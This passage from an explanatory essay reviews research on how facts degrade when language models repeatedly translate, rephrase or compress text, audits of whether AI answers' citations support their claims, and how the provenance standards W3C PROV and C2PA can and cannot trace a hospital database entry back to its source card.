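*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested an extreme form of that risk. A model translated 150 short texts from each of three collections (news, book summaries and film scripts) from English into another language and back, 100 times in a row. A second model counted how many statements in each new version the original text supported.

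In one news story, a lorry driver was fined after his load of slabs fell and wrote off a passing car. A small Llama model repeatedly translated the story into Thai and back. By the tenth round, it was about a fined bus. By the hundredth, it was about a small car receiving $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a rock and an explosion.

How fast a text decayed depended heavily on the setup. On the news articles, the Llama model lost facts about four and a half times faster when translating through Thai than through French. When each round went through French, Thai, Chinese and German, only about 5% of the statements still matched the original after ten rounds. When the randomness of the model's output was set close to zero, translation through French lost a little in the first two rounds and then held steady. Stricter instructions not to add or omit anything also helped.

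Translating text through Thai is unlike maintaining a wiki. The models also had only seven to nine billion parameters, so today's best models would do far better. In another task, closer to wiki editing, models repeatedly rephrased 30 news articles. The articles lost facts more steadily than in the translation test, and the loss had not levelled off after 100 rounds.

As with any extract, a fact that one version loses stays lost unless the model happens to have it from elsewhere. Suppose each rewrite has a 2% chance of altering a particular dose. After 20 successive rewrites, the dose has about a 67% chance (0.98 to the power of 20) of still being right. If the model instead writes each new version from the card, the dose in the latest version has a 98% chance of being right, however many versions came before. A wiki with a source folder can limit these errors by occasionally rebuilding pages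 from the folder instead of always editing the last version.

Shortening does more damage than rephrasing. *KV-LTM* cites a test in which compressing 2,000 stored facts about 37-fold made 60% of them irrecoverable. In the same test, three successive rounds of compression lost 54% of a project's constraints, which summaries tend to treat as minor details. It also cites a finding that ChatGPT's memory feature often recorded evidence correctly at first, then altered it when compressing the history.

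### Do the citations support the answers?

Researchers have been checking AI citations since at least 2023. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) reports that early audits found systems frequently citing sources that do not support their claims. It adds that researchers treat each audited answer as a stable fact about the system, although the same question can bring up different sources on another day.

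*An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Kevin Wu and colleagues, 2025), the largest medical audit, put 800 medical questions to seven models and used software to compare about 58,000 statements with their cited sources. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. GPT-4o with web search was at the better end of that range, yet about 30% of its individual statements lacked support. Doctors who checked a sample largely agreed with the software. The models date from 2024, and the gap between the best and the worst is evidence that looking sources up helps.

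*Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (Cochran, 2026) compared two of the designs above on newer models. A retrieval system and a model-written wiki answered the same 13 questions about 24 research papers, with Claude Opus 4.7 writing the answers for both. Two other models judged the answers. The wiki's answers were much better at connecting findings from different papers, but used about 21 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) per question. A retrieval system that first split each question into smaller ones closed most of the gap with less than a third of the wiki's tokens.

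Cochran also checked whether the citations supported the claims, and at first got the answer badly wrong:

| Share of cited claims that their citations supported | Retrieval | Wiki |
|---|---|---|
| Model as judge, first version | 18.9% | 40.2% |
| Model as judge, after correction | 53.8% | 41.5% |
| Two human checkers, 50 claims from each system | 78% and 78% | 78% and 86% |

The scoring program had passed the judge only the first 1,500 characters of each cited passage. Nearly all of the retrieval system's passages were longer than that and none of the wiki's were, so the program had cut off evidence the judge needed to check the retrieval system's claims. Cochran found the fault after comparing the judge's scores with those of the human checkers, and could rescore the same claims because the full passages still existed.

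The human figures are too close, and the sample too small, to show that either system cites better. They also measure different things, because the retrieval system cited passages from the papers while the wiki cited its own pages. Cochran did not test whether those pages match the papers. If the pages were right 95% of the time (an invented figure) and the citations supported 86% of the claims, only about 82% of the claims would have support from a paper. The wiki's answers also left more claims uncited, 24% compared with the retrieval system's 12%.

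Cited pages may now be AI-written too. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search engines, and a detector of AI-written text flagged some of the pages they cited. Such detectors miss some AI-written text and flag some human writing. An AI-written page may well be accurate, but a reader who follows a citation to one may find another model's summary with no source.

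### What W3C PROV and C2PA can prove

Two technical standards could record the links these systems need. One is PROV, a set of specifications that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013. It describes history in terms of entities (things), activities that use or produce them, and agents who are responsible. In the hospital's case, the scan and the database row are entities, the extraction run of May 2026 is an activity, and the hospital is an agent. A PROV record can show that the run used the scan and generated the row, and that the row derives from the scan. A program can follow these links from an answer back to the card.

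PROV also has rules that catch impossible histories, such as a run that used a scan before the scan existed. But it can't check whether the row matches the scan. If the row gives Annie Tranter's surname as "Turner", it is still true that the row was derived from her card.

C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, is a group of technology and media companies whose standard adds a digital signature. Its "content credentials" travel with a file and work as follows:

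1. The software that makes or edits the file lists what it did, including any use of AI and any earlier files it used.
2. It computes a hash of the file, a short code like a checksum.
3. It signs the list and the hash with a private key, and attaches a certificate that identifies the signer.
4. Anyone who receives the file can recompute the hash and check the signature.

A successful check shows that the holder of that key signed this history and that nobody has changed the file or the history since. It doesn't show that the history is true or that the content matches its source. If a faulty Xerox scanner with a signing key had turned a 65 on the page into an 85, the signature would still have been valid.

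Signatures are still useful where the source survives. If an extract's credentials include the hash of the scan, a reader can prove that the scan on the screen is the file the software read. If the hospital has deleted the scan, the hash still proves that it existed, but nobody can recover the dose from it.

In April 2026 the Library of Congress published a call to action on these questions for libraries, archives and museums. *Content Authenticity and Provenance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Murray, 2026) asks them to invest in research, work together, press the technology industry for open standards, and share results quickly, including lessons from what went wrong. The call takes no position for or against using AI. It grew out of a working group that has studied C2PA since January 2025, according to *New Community of Practice for Exploring Content Provenance and Authenticity*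 (Potter, Brador and Murray, 2025).

In the longer white paper behind the call, which has the same title, Murray and Sternfeld (2026) leave it to researchers and subject experts to judge whether a source's content is true. They also note that archives have long kept good histories of their files in their own systems, but websites and social media often strip that information out when they copy a file. A missing credential therefore shows very little, since a genuine scan may have lost its credentials in copying. To address this, C2PA lets publishers add an invisible watermark that software can use to find the credentials again.

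Much of what the hospital needs is older and simpler than either standard. Library catalogues have a field, MARC 883, that records whether a machine generated a piece of data, wholly or in part. If the hospital's database had a similar column, along with the card number and a link to the scan, a reader could trace any dose to its card. The signature would matter mainly if somebody accused the hospital of altering the scan.
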